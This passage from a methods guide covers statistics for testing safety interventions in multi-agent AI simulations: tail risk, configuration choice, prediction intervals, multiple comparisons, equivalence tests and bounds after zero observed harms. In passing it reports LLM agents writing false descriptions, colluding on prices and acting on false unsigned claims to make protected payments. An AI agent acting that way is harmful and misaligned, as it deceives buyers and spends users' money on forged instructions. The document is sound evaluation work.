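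A quantile is the level of harm that a stated share of runs falls at or below. In the invented example, the 80th percentile is 0 and the 90th is 40, so a researcher who chose between them after seeing the data could report either success or failure.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average outcome in the worst share α of cases. It is less sensitive to such a choice because it averages over the whole tail. With α = 100% it equals the mean, which is 6 here. It rises to 12 for the worst half of runs, 24 for the worst quarter and 40 for the worst tenth. For researchers who care about the hardest tasks, Agarwal and colleagues suggest a version of CVaR that takes the mean of the lowest quarter of scores.

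*Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) applies CVaR both to the final results of separate training runs and to repeated trials of one trained agent. Only separate training runs can show whether a safety penalty sometimes produces a dangerous population. In the 2019 paper, the algorithm with the best median was not always the most reliable. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) applies CVaR to repeated trials of agents trained to defend computer networks.

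Researchers can also define a collapse in advance, for example as a run with more than 20 harms, and report how often it happens. This rate is easy to understand, but it doesn't distinguish 21 harms from 2,000, so it needs to be reported with the size of the worst outcomes.

All tail measures have large sampling errors because they depend on few runs. For the worst quarter in the invented case, the bootstrap interval runs from 0 to 40, the full range of the data. The estimated probability of collapse is 15%, with an exact 95% interval from 3% to 38%. A standard test of three collapses in 20 runs against none in 20 gives p = 0.23. The rise of 1 in the mean is also uncertain, with an interval from about −6 to 8. These 40 runs don't establish that the intervention is harmful, but they give a strong reason to investigate the three collapses and carry out more runs before anyone relies on the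 IQM.

With fewer runs, the disasters could easily have gone unnoticed. If 15% of runs collapse, an experiment with five runs will have no collapses 44% of the time.

Pooling configurations before calculating a tail measure can also hide a disaster in one of them. If the large market has about 150 false descriptions per run with or without the intervention, its runs will fill the worst quarter in both conditions, and the tail measure will miss a disaster in the small market. It is safer to calculate the tail measure within each configuration and then compare conditions.

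### How the choice of maps can change the result

Even a good summary can't correct for a biased selection of configurations. Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*. They applied the tools from Agarwal and colleagues to the original data from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), which had five runs of each of four algorithms on 14 maps. On all 14 maps, QMIX performed better than the simpler VDN and learned from less experience.

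Gorsane and colleagues then repeated the analysis on six of the maps, two easy, two medium and two hard. QMIX and VDN now performed equally well, and VDN needed less training experience. The selection would not have looked suspicious in a paper, because six maps with an even spread of difficulty is a common choice.

One of the six maps was corridor, on which earlier work had reported win rates of 0% for both algorithms before tuning. A map that neither algorithm can win, or that both always win, counts as a tie and pulls the probability of improvement towards 50%. Adding such maps makes a benchmark look broader but gives no information about which algorithm is better.

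There are 3,003 ways to choose six maps from 14, and one example can't show how many of them would remove QMIX's lead, or that anyone chose maps after seeing the results. But researchers have had plenty of freedom to do so. *Overcoming Environmental Meta-Stationarity in MARL via Adaptive Curriculum and Counterfactual Group Advantage* (2025) reports that six earlier SMAC papers each used between four and 11 maps, and uses nearly 20 itself.

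Gorsane and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers specify a compulsory set of maps. Safety simulations rarely have an established benchmark, so researchers could instead list their configurations before the first run and publish the results for each. Readers could then apply their own weights, or leave out one configuration at a time to see whether the conclusion depends on it.

Results can also depend on choices other than the map. *MARL-BattleGrounds* (2026) cites a football simulation in which an agent trained against a fixed copy of an earlier agent learned to beat that copy but played poorly against the game's built-in opponent. A filter tested against only one kind of attacker could fail in the same way. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) tested well-known algorithms on a wider range of cooperative tasks and found that leading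 methods can perform worse than standard baselines. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), the algorithm that looked best depended on the metric, the data and the amount of tuning.

### A safety instruction that backfired in Japanese

An intervention's effect can differ between configurations in direction as well as size. *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) placed ten LLM agents in a simulated residential facility, under increasingly coercive pressure from an authority for 15 turns. The intervention was an instruction of about 200 tokens to refuse harmful requests and respect human dignity. In the first study, 0, 2, 5, 8 or all 10 agents received it, and the group spoke either English or Japanese. Each of these ten combinations had 15 runs on Llama 3.3 70B, 150 in total.

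The outcome was an index of "collective pathology", based mainly on keyword counts. It combines the share of messages with private thoughts, the share with sexual content and the share with protective language. Fukui standardises each share by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, then adds the first two and subtracts the third.

In English, the index fell from 1.27 when no agent had the instruction to −1.22 when all ten did. In Japanese, it rose from −0.52 to 1.00. As effect sizes (Hedges' g, which is Cohen's d with a small-sample correction), these are −1.84, with a 95% interval from −3.24 to −1.06, and +0.77, with an interval from 0.06 to 1.92. Fukui calls the Japanese result "alignment backfire". Later studies in the same paper repeated the comparison:

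| Model | Runs per condition | Effect in English | Effect in Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, first study | 15 | −1.84 | +0.77 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, third study | 15 | −2.72 | +0.53 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10 | −1.21 | −0.50 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 10 | −0.62 | −0.14 |

The English effects average −1.6 and the Japanese ones +0.2. The average of all eight effects, −0.72, looks like a fairly strong benefit but describes neither language well. A company that tested only in English would expect far too much from the instruction in Japanese.

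The evidence for a reversal is weaker than the evidence that the benefit was smaller in Japanese. The reversal appeared only with Llama, and an approximate interval for the repeat in the third study runs from −0.2 to 1.3. The abstract describes all four studies as preregistered, but the first was exploratory, and all the hypotheses it took from a pilot failed. The instruction was in English in every condition, so the Japanese groups may have reacted to a switch of language, as Fukui acknowledges. The experiment could not test this without a Japanese version of the instruction.

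The weights within the index also affect the conclusion. In Fukui's second study, which covered 16 languages, the instruction raised the index in eight languages and lowered it in the other eight. Sexual content fell by almost the same amount in both groups, and protective language rose slightly in both. Only private thoughts differed clearly, increasing in the first group but not the second. Whether the instruction "backfired" in the first group therefore depends mostly on whether a private thought counts as harm.

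Fukui reports that the two groups separate completely (p < 0.001), but any list of numbers separates completely when sorted by sign. The study's second stage provides a better test because it produced new data, from runs in which three, five or seven of the ten agents had the instruction. Between three and seven agents, the index rose by 0.11 in the first group and fell by 0.10 in the second. That difference of 0.21 has a standard error of about 0.22, so the new runs give little support to the division, although they cover only part of the range from zero to ten agents.

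### Predicting the effect in a new configuration

A random-effects model treats the differences between configurations as something to estimate. Let y<sub>i</sub> be the measured effect in configuration i. Then

y<sub>i</sub> = μ + u<sub>i</sub> + e<sub>i</sub>

Here μ is the average effect over a population of configurations, and u<sub>i</sub> is the amount by which the true effect in configuration i differs from it. The error e<sub>i</sub> comes from the limited number of runs. The u<sub>i</sub> have standard deviation τ. If τ is zero, the intervention has the same effect in every configuration and the measured effects differ only by chance. If τ is larger than μ, the effect in a new configuration will often have the opposite sign from μ.

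For example, the table of results lists the average index in each of the 16 languages with and without the instruction, from 15 planned runs each. Its separate column of differences doesn't match these averages. For Dutch, the column shows +1.87, but the averages differ by +0.19. The 16 differences calculated from the averages have a mean of −0.17 and a standard deviation of 0.46.

Part of that spread is noise. The published variances and correlations imply that the index varied between runs of the same condition with a standard deviation of about 1.11. If this was similar in all languages, each difference has a standard error of 1.11 × √(2/15) ≈ 0.41. Subtracting the variance due to noise gives

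τ ≈ √(0.46² − 0.41²) ≈ 0.21

Most of the variation between languages could therefore be chance. Even if the true effect were −0.17 in every language, about five of the 16 would show an increase. But τ is hard to estimate. Its 95% interval runs from 0 to about 0.6, so the data are compatible with anything from no differences between languages to differences several times as large as the average effect.

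With these figures, we can calculate four 95% intervals that answer different questions:

| Question | Interval for the change in the index |
|---|---|
| What is the average effect in exactly these 16 languages? | −0.37 to 0.03 |
| What is the average effect in the population of languages they represent? | −0.41 to 0.07 |
| What is the true effect in one further language? | −0.7 to 0.3 |
| What would a new study of one further language measure, with 15 runs per condition? | −1.2 to 0.8 |

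The interval for a further language is called a prediction interval. Its formula is

average effect ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

where SE is the standard error of the average, here 0.46/√16 ≈ 0.11, and t is about 2.13 for 16 configurations. The interval for the average uses only SE, which shrinks towards zero as researchers add configurations. The prediction interval also contains τ, so it never becomes narrower than about ±2τ. An average can be very precise and still say little about the next place where someone uses the intervention.

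A prediction interval also needs a reasonable number of configurations. For a new measured result, the interval extends about 2.2 standard deviations of the observed effects on either side of the average with 16 configurations, 3.0 with five and 5.0 with three. With only one configuration, researchers cannot estimate τ, however many runs they carry out. For predicting new settings, spreading runs over more configurations is usually better than adding runs to the existing ones.

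### A fixed list or a sample

The appropriate interval depends on what the claim covers. A company that will use the instruction in exactly three languages should test all three, report each result and weight the results by expected use. It doesn't need τ, because it isn't predicting results in any other language. If the claim is that the instruction works "across languages", the tested languages are a sample, and the interval must allow for the languages nobody tested.

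The usual bootstrap resamples only the runs within each configuration, so it treats the set of configurations as fixed. Agarwal and colleagues also resampled the games, to estimate how the results would change with a different set of games. On 55 Atari games, this produced much wider intervals because performance varied so much from game to game. Papers that report the narrower interval but draw conclusions about games in general understate their uncertainty.

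Fukui chose the 16 languages to cover a wide range of individualism scores and several writing systems, rather than drawing them at random, and they include no Dravidian, Bantu or Austronesian language. A prediction interval from these data might be reasonable for Danish, which resembles several languages on the list, but is much more speculative for Tamil or Swahili. Related languages may also respond alike, in which case these 16 provide less information than 16 independent languages would.

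Simulations have an advantage here because a program can generate new configurations at random. The researchers could specify ranges for the number of sellers, the prices and the share of broken goods, draw 30 markets from those ranges and run both conditions in each. Gorsane and colleagues cite an earlier proposal to tune algorithms on one random set of environments and evaluate them on another. The prediction interval would apply to any new market drawn from the researchers' ranges, but not to markets outside them.

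## Intervals, tests and claims of no difference

With only five runs, the choice of formula for a confidence interval can matter almost as much as the data. Averages, such as an economy's mean toxicity, need a different formula from proportions, such as the share of runs that collapse. Records from several agents in the same run need a third approach.

### Intervals for averages

For the average of n runs with standard deviation s, Student's interval is

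average ± t × s/√n

As in the t-test, the multiplier t accounts for the uncertainty in estimating the standard deviation from few runs. For a 95% interval, it is 4.30 with three runs, 2.78 with five and 2.26 with ten. Researchers who use the usual 1.96 instead get an interval that covers the true average only 88% of the time with five runs and 81% with three.

Aiersilan and Savitt report the toxicity of their strict economy as 0.2996 ± 0.0105 over five seeds. The second number is a standard deviation, and they calculated it with the formula for a complete population, which divides the squared deviations by n. Estimating the spread of all possible runs from a sample requires dividing by n − 1, which raises the standard deviation to 0.0105 × √(5/4) = 0.0117. The 95% interval is

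0.2996 ± 2.78 × 0.0117/√5 = 0.2996 ± 0.0146

or about 0.285 to 0.314. A reader who mistook the published "±" for an interval would have thought it ran from 0.289 to 0.310.

Welch's interval compares two conditions without assuming that they vary equally:

difference ± t × √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

A further formula gives t, which is larger when one condition varies much more than the other. For the fine in the second-hand market, Welch's interval runs from −1.1 to 11.1, almost the same as the earlier one. SWARM's circuit breaker lowered toxicity from 0.3265 to 0.2996, and Welch's interval for that reduction runs from 0.011 to 0.043 (p ≈ 0.004). The reduction is therefore unlikely to be noise, if we ignore for now that it came from the best of five thresholds.

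Both intervals assume that averages roughly follow a bell curve, which is doubtful for a few skewed counts. In the second CoordX World study, the five runs with record proof had between 2 and 123 crimes, with an average of 52. Student's interval runs from −13 to 117, which includes impossible negative counts. Taking logarithms first gives an interval of 3 to 195, but this is for the geometric mean (25 crimes), which is a poor guide to the total harm. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) includes a conference checklist under which authors should avoid symmetric error bars with impossible values and state whether a bar shows a standard deviation or a standard error.

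### Intervals for proportions

Suppose 3 of 20 runs collapse. The simplest interval for the true collapse rate uses a normal approximation, p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed share of runs that collapse and n is the number of runs. Here the interval's lower limit is below zero, and if every run had the same outcome, its width would be zero.

Wilson's interval avoids both problems. It contains every rate p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share, using the standard error that p itself would produce. Solving for p gives

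[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96. The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact probabilities. Its upper limit is the rate at which three or fewer collapses would happen 2.5% of the time, and its lower limit is the rate at which three or more would. A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution of how plausible each rate was before the experiment, and updates it with the data. If all rates were equally plausible, the result is a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + collapses and 1 + other runs.

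| Method | 3 collapses in 20 runs | 1 collapse in 5 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | −1% to 31% | −15% to 55% |
| Wilson | 5% to 36% | 4% to 62% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 3% to 38% | 1% to 72% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally plausible | 5% to 36% | 4% to 64% |

The Clopper-Pearson interval guarantees at least 95% coverage, so it is usually wider than necessary, while the Wilson interval's coverage can fall slightly below 95% for some true rates. For a claim that collapses are rare, the wider interval seems safer. None of these methods can give a precise estimate from five runs, since one collapse in five is compatible with collapses being rare and with collapses happening in most runs. As before, n is the number of runs, not agents.

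### The argument over normal approximations

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting a standard error with each language model's test score and using the normal approximation to calculate a 95% interval, which is the score ± 1.96 standard errors. Miller treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions. By the central limit theorem, the average score over many independent questions roughly follows a bell curve even if the scores on individual questions do not. In one example, Miller calculates that detecting a three-point difference between two models takes about 1,000 questions.

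Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object that many tests are now far smaller, some with only 15 or 20 questions. They simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions for models with known true success rates. Even with 100 questions, the 95% normal interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Wilson's interval and the Bayesian interval did much better with little data.

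Miller and Bowyer and colleagues disagree less than their titles suggest. Miller's argument requires a large number of questions, and Bowyer and colleagues accept normal approximations for tests with thousands. They clearly advise against these approximations for a simulation with five or even 50 runs, but their evidence comes mostly from right-or-wrong answers. For continuous outcomes, such as toxicity, Student's t-interval already corrects for much of the error that comes from having few runs.

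The case for Bayesian intervals is also weaker than Bowyer and colleagues' results suggest. They drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that their Bayesian method assumed, which guarantees correct coverage on average. In further tests with other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the normal ones. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also looked at worst-case coverage, for tests with 15 to 100 items. For paired yes-or-no data, an older formula by Bonett and Price had better worst-case coverage than a Bayesian method and ran much faster.

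Arawjo's software for analysing such tests reports no statistics for fewer than 15 observations. That cutoff is partly a matter of judgement, but it would exclude every five-seed comparison discussed so far. Student's t-interval is exact even with five runs if the outcomes are normally distributed, but five runs are too few to check whether they are.

### Resampling runs

The bootstrap resamples the observed runs and needs no formula for the distribution. But five runs give only 126 distinct resamples, so 5,000 repeats mostly produce duplicates.

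The resulting interval is also too narrow, partly because the method doesn't account for the error in estimating the spread from few runs. With bell-shaped data and five runs, a bootstrap interval is about 63% as wide as Student's t-interval and covers the true average about 85% of the time. De Curtò and de Zarzà report a bootstrap interval of 0.730 to 0.744 for CMAG's Ethical Cooperation Score over five seeds. Student's t-interval would be about 0.726 to 0.748.

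Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages, and Bowyer and colleagues found that its intervals contained the true value too rarely. Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 observations. Intervals from a variant called the smooth bootstrap still contained the true value often enough on numerical scores, but they became too wide as the sample grew.

Nested data, with several agents or messages per run, require a cluster bootstrap, which draws whole runs with everything inside them. Zhu and colleagues did this 5,000 times with tasks, keeping each task's repeats together. The method preserves the correlation within a run, but its precision still depends on the number of runs, so with five runs it has the same 126 possible samples and the same problem. When every task has the same outcome, the interval can have zero width, which Zhu and colleagues warn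 does not imply certainty about new tasks.

Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add the correlations within each group to the usual formula. On DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one (1.34 against 0.44). If all runs have the same number of agents, the clustered formula gives almost the same result as calculating a standard error from the run averages. With five runs, however, it is 11% too small, and multiplying it by 1.96 instead of 2.78 makes the interval much too narrow. For a simple average, it is easier and safer to reduce each run to one number and use Student's interval. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026), on planning the precision of model evaluations, cites a 2008 paper by Cameron, Gelbach and Miller on improving the bootstrap for clustered data.

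### Hierarchical Bayesian models

A hierarchical model describes the levels of the data explicitly. Suppose each agent in run i breaks a rule with probability θ<sub>i</sub>, which varies between runs around an overall rate θ. Bowyer and colleagues model this situation, with groups of related questions in place of runs, as

θ<sub>i</sub> ~ Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ))

The larger d is, the more similar the rates are across runs. The intraclass correlation is 1/(d + 1). A program tries many combinations of θ and d, weights each by how well it predicts the data, and reports the range of θ that holds the middle 95% of the weight. In their simulations, this was the only method with correct coverage for grouped data at every sample size.

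Five runs contain little information about how much runs differ, so the prior for d has a large influence on the interval. The prior in this model puts half its weight on intraclass correlations above 0.59, which is cautious when agents in the same run behave almost independently. Another researcher could reasonably choose a different prior and get a different interval, so a good report would show the result under at least two priors.

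Government institutes have started to promote such models. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, proposed hierarchical Bayesian models for evaluations with nested structure and high costs. The documentation for the *HiBayES* software is aimed at people who have already explored their data and the candidate models. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which describes models that estimate how difficult each question is and how much of the variation comes from each source. Arawjo says that Keller and colleagues analyse only yes-or-no data and acknowledge that very small benchmarks limit what any conventional method can do.

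NIST has also drafted voluntary practices for choosing automated benchmarks, running them and reporting the results, as Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes. Both NIST documents concern benchmarks, so applying their advice to a multi-agent simulation means treating each run like a benchmark question. A simulation study usually has far fewer runs than a benchmark has questions.

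### When a model scores the outcome

An interval reflects random variation, but not consistent errors in the measurement. Suppose a language model counts deceptive messages in the second-hand market and tends to rate long messages as deceptive. If the fine makes sellers write longer messages, the model will count more deceptive messages even if sellers are no more deceptive than before. Extra runs will narrow the interval but won't correct this error.

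Arawjo found that such biases can produce many false positives even when the model agrees well with human raters. On ratings from 1 to 5, the risk was highest at agreement levels of 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers often call almost perfect. This is probably because a consistent scorer adds little noise, so even a small bias towards one condition becomes statistically significant.

The remedy is prediction-powered inference, which uses human labels for a random part of the data. In its basic form, the estimate is

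average model score on everything + average of (human score − model score) on the labelled part

The second term corrects the bias, and the interval includes the uncertainty of the correction. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human labels. If the squared correlation between model and human scores is 0.4, adding the model's scores helps about as much as having 50% more human labels. If it is below 0.2, Arawjo considers the scoring model too poor to use. In a simulation, the calculation also has to group labelled messages by run, since 50 messages from one run count as only one independent observation.

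### Why no CMAG result could pass

De Curtò and de Zarzà ran each of their three methods five times and used the Mann-Whitney test to compare each pair of methods on five measures, for 15 comparisons in total. The test pairs every run of one method with every run of the other and counts how often the first scores higher. CMAG scored higher than the unconstrained procedure in all 25 pairings on each of four measures: overall score, autonomy, integrity and fairness.

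That is the strongest possible result on this test. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 252 ways, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/252 = 0.0079. De Curtò and de Zarzà then applied the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons. With 15 comparisons, the smallest possible corrected p-value was 15 × 0.0079 = 0.12, so no result could have been significant at the 5% level. With six runs per method, the smallest p-value would have been 2/924 = 0.0022, or 0.032 after correction.

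They acknowledge that five runs were too few for the corrected test and rely on effect sizes instead, such as d = 4.9 for the overall score. A Welch t-test, which takes the size of the difference into account, gives a p-value of about 0.0005 from the published figures, and this stays below 0.01 after correction. The test assumes normally distributed outcomes, but the gap is so large that it seems safe to conclude that CMAG scores higher than the unconstrained procedure in this simulator.

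The comparison with the plain filter is much less certain. The uncorrected p-value is 0.22, which corresponds to CMAG doing better in 19 of 25 pairings. The published difference of 0.011 and effect size of 1.0 imply a 95% interval from about −0.005 to 0.027, so the filter could be slightly better. De Curtò and de Zarzà also report that the methods ranked in the same order in every seed. This is some evidence for CMAG, but five wins in five pairs give a two-sided p-value of 2/32, or about 0.06. The paper doesn't give an interval for the differences within seeds, which might be narrower. Its abstract nevertheless presents this comparison as confirmation that hard constraints are not enough.

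### Many comparisons

Researchers correct for multiple comparisons because each additional test increases the chance of a false positive. If an intervention has no effect on 15 independent outcomes, each tested at the 5% level, the probability of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95<sup>15</sup>, or 54%. The Bonferroni correction keeps this probability at or below 5%, but it makes real effects harder to detect.

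Holm's method gives the same protection as Bonferroni's and never finds fewer effects. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, where m is the number of tests, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on until one fails. Suppose the fine is tested on four outcomes, with p-values of 0.001, 0.014, 0.02 and 0.04. Bonferroni compares each with 0.0125, and only the first passes. Holm's thresholds are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, and all four pass. Holm's method would not have helped CMAG, however, because it compares the smallest p-value with the same threshold as Bonferroni.

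If the overall score had been the single primary outcome, there would have been only three comparisons, and the result against the unconstrained procedure would have passed with p = 0.024. Researchers choose the primary outcome before the experiment, and it determines whether the claim succeeds. They still report the other outcomes, but as secondary results that need confirmation. A rise in a harm such as collusion deserves a follow-up even if the harm was a secondary outcome and the rise is not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

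The size of a correction depends on which comparisons researchers count, and they can choose these after seeing the data. For SWARM's circuit breaker, the p-value of about 0.004 becomes 0.017 after correction for the four alternatives to the highest threshold. But the same series of experiments also varied the tax, the audits and the fading of reputations, and correcting for all 17 comparisons gives about 0.07. Both choices are defensible, so the only good protection is to decide which comparisons to count before seeing the data.

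### Fixing the analysis before the runs

Pre-registration means publishing the study plan before collecting the data. A useful plan specifies the hypothesis, the primary outcome, the number of runs, the rules for excluding runs and the exact analysis. CoordX World pre-registered its hypotheses. Before collecting formal responses, Zhu and colleagues fixed their tasks, prompts, model versions, scoring rules and the checks for deciding which models would count.

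A fixed rule for selecting models can still be a bad one. In one of Zhu and colleagues' experiments, models had to pass a pilot that tested their behaviour as well as the format of their answers, and only Llama passed. It never took a protected action when attackers controlled too few signers, and always did when they controlled enough. In another experiment, the same model acted on 98.3% of false claims that had no signature. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their rule excluded cautious models with valid answers, so the first result describes a selected model under one protocol.

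Reporting only the most favourable of several settings introduces a bias that no interval can reveal. For example, in *MARO*, Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues (2026) compared a team of five agents that answers questions about Korean policy reports with a simpler system, scoring correctness from 0 to 2 on 100 questions. The team led by 0.060 when the scoring model could see a record of its work, with an interval from −0.080 to 0.200. It trailed by 0.010 when the scoring model saw only the answers, and by 0.118 when a different language model wrote them. Publishing only the first result would have suggested a small advantage. The team's lead in completeness was more robust, at 0.226 with an interval from 0.115 to 0.344 when the scoring model saw only the answers.

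Khoeurn and colleagues use multiverse analysis, in which researchers report the result for every reasonable combination of choices. A simulation study could do the same for its scoring models, prompts and time limits. This is most useful when the researchers had no strong reason beforehand to prefer one combination.

### Why a non-significant result does not show equality

A test can fail to find a difference because there is none or because the experiment was too small. The p-value alone does not distinguish between these cases. The effect of the fine in the second-hand market was not significant, but its interval included a reduction of 11 false descriptions per run, most of the baseline total.

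In one of SWARM's companion experiments, Aiersilan and Savitt ran 54 episodes with two Claude models, some under system prompts that told agents to behave badly. None of 19 comparisons was significant after Holm's correction, which they describe as "strict alignment robustness". But for any comparison to be significant, the smallest p-value had to be below 0.05/19 = 0.0026. Even a comparison that used all 54 episodes, split evenly between two conditions, would have had only about a 12% chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation at that threshold. They acknowledge in their limitations section that the sample was small and the power low, but their conclusions about robustness don't reflect this.

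Correcting for multiple comparisons protects against false positives, which is sensible when researchers claim that an intervention works. When they claim that no harm occurred, missing real harm is the more dangerous error, and the correction makes this more likely with each added comparison. A researcher could make almost any system look robust by testing enough outcomes with few runs.

However, Aiersilan and Savitt treat one small difference as real. They call the marginally higher toxicity of agents with safety instructions a "safety-trained paradox" and attribute it to the scorer's reaction to cautious language. If the experiment was too noisy to establish the other differences, it can't establish this one either.

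De Curtò and de Zarzà make a similar claim without any test. They call CMAG's outcomes "statistically indistinguishable" whether most candidate policies broke the rules or few did. CMAG scored 0.741 in both cases, but the published comparison gives only one score for each and no variation between seeds, so readers can't tell how large a difference chance could have hidden.

### Equivalence and non-inferiority

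To show that two conditions are practically the same, researchers first have to define the equivalence margin, Δ, which is the largest difference that would not matter. They then assume that the difference is at least Δ in either direction, rather than zero as in a standard test, and look for evidence against this. The equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests, one for a difference of +Δ or more and one for −Δ or less. Both tests reject these differences at the 5% level exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −Δ and +Δ.

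In SWARM, for example, average toxicity was 0.2996 with audits and 0.2985 without them, and the 90% interval for the difference runs from about −0.012 to 0.014. Aiersilan and Savitt could have claimed equivalence if they had decided in advance that a change of 0.03, a tenth of the usual toxicity, was unimportant, but not if they had set the margin at 0.01. Choosing 0.03 after seeing the interval would not establish equivalence.

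A non-inferiority test is a one-sided equivalence test, used when only a change for the worse matters. Suppose a cheaper method of checking sales is acceptable if it adds at most two false descriptions per run. The researchers need an interval for the increase whose upper limit is below two, and the lower limit doesn't matter. Both kinds of test can require many runs. With the market's standard deviation of 4.06 and no true difference, showing equivalence within two false descriptions takes about 70 runs per condition for 80% power.

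Zhu and colleagues came close to such a test. They varied the route a message took to an agent but kept its final text the same, and measured how often the agent took a protected action, such as a payment, based on a false claim. Of 27 comparisons, 26 had 95% intervals entirely within ±10 percentage points. The exception was a reduction of 6.7 points, with an interval from 2.5 to 11.7. These intervals are much better evidence that the effects are small than a list of non-significant p-values would be. Zhu and colleagues still decline to claim equivalence, because they had set the ten-point limit in advance as a criterion for large effects, not as an equivalence margin.

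The caution is justified, since ten points could mean one more wrongful payment in every ten false claims. The margin should be based on the intended use, such as how many extra payments a company could detect and reverse. A claim that at least some of 27 comparisons are equivalent needs a correction for multiple testing, but a claim that all of them are equivalent does not, because every test has to pass.

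### Tests or estimates

Some researchers would prefer to drop significance tests and report only effect sizes and intervals. Arawjo favours this approach, called estimation, but his software still offers p-values because many journals and readers expect them. The main argument for estimation is that a p-value mixes the size of an effect with the precision of the measurement. In the CMAG study, the rank test gave a p-value of 0.0079 for both autonomy and fairness, although their effect sizes differed (10.7 and 7.9). An interval shows how large an effect might be and how much remains uncertain.

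The argument for tests is that someone must eventually decide whether to use the intervention. A test with a threshold fixed in advance limits how often that decision is wrong, and makes it harder to call the result encouraging no matter what it is. Researchers who report only intervals can still argue afterwards about which values count as success.

Most of this conflict disappears if researchers report an interval and fix a margin beforehand. Bowyer and colleagues point out that a two-sided 5% test of no difference gives the same answer as checking whether the matching 95% interval contains zero. They also note that both methods have the same weaknesses with few data, so replacing p-values with intervals does not make five runs more informative.

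Bayesian methods answer more directly by giving the probability that one condition is better. If we assume beforehand that every possible effect of the fine is equally plausible, the ten market runs give a probability of about 96% that it reduces false descriptions. This probability may seem high for a non-significant result, but it depends on a generous prior. If we instead expected most fines to change the count by less than five in either direction, and no change on average, the probability would be about 91% and the estimated reduction would fall from 5 to 2.4. Researchers could base the prior on earlier trials of similar interventions, and they should state it before the runs, as they should an equivalence margin.

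## Zero recorded harms, rare harms and results built into the simulator

Prior beliefs matter most when an experiment records no harm. Suppose eight runs of the second-hand market end without collusion on prices. If the sellers set their own prices, they might still collude in a ninth run, but if the market program sets every price, they cannot collude on prices however many runs there are.

Statisticians distinguish sampling zeros, where the count could have been positive, from structural zeros, where it could not (*An AIC-type information criterion evaluating theory-based hypotheses for contingency tables*). *A comparison of zero-inflated and hurdle models for modeling zero-inflated count data* gives the example of a study of risky behaviour, in which some people score zero because they are never at risk and others because they happened not to take the risk during the study. Both zeros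 look the same in a table of results, but only the sampling zero needs a confidence interval.

### What a clean record leaves possible

Let p be the probability that a run contains a harm. If the runs are independent, the probability that all n of them are clean is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>

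For eight runs, 0.05<sup>1/8</sup> is 0.688, so the bound is 31%. An intervention that fails in almost a third of runs would still produce eight runs without a failure one time in twenty.

For larger n, the bound is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. It comes from taking logarithms, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, and then replacing ln(1 − p) with −p, which is close to it when p is small. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) reminded surgeons of this rule when some were reporting series of keyhole operations without a single death or complication. The paper recommends the rule for more than 30 patients.

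| Clean runs | Exact upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 8 | 31% | 38% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

This bound puts the whole 5% error on one side. The two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval splits that error between both sides, so its upper limit after eight clean runs is 37%.

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) uses the exact formula to plan small medical trials. Up to 31% of patients who take the cancer drug cisplatin are expected to lose some hearing permanently. If seven patients also receive a protective treatment and none of them loses hearing, we can be 90% confident that the true rate with the treatment is below 31%. That is enough to justify a larger trial, but Carter and Woolson warn against concluding from a few cases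 without harm that a treatment is harmless.

Counting rounds instead of runs doesn't improve the bound. Eight clean runs of the market contain 800 clean rounds, which gives a bound of 0.37% per round. But each run has 100 rounds, so even if the rounds were independent, the probability of a harm somewhere in a run could still be as high as 31%.

A clean record also depends on how the researchers looked for harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the detection was, how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. If a program detects collusion in only half of the runs where it happens, the bound after eight clean runs doubles to 62%. And if sellers need 200 rounds to learn to collude, 100-round runs provide no evidence about whether they will.

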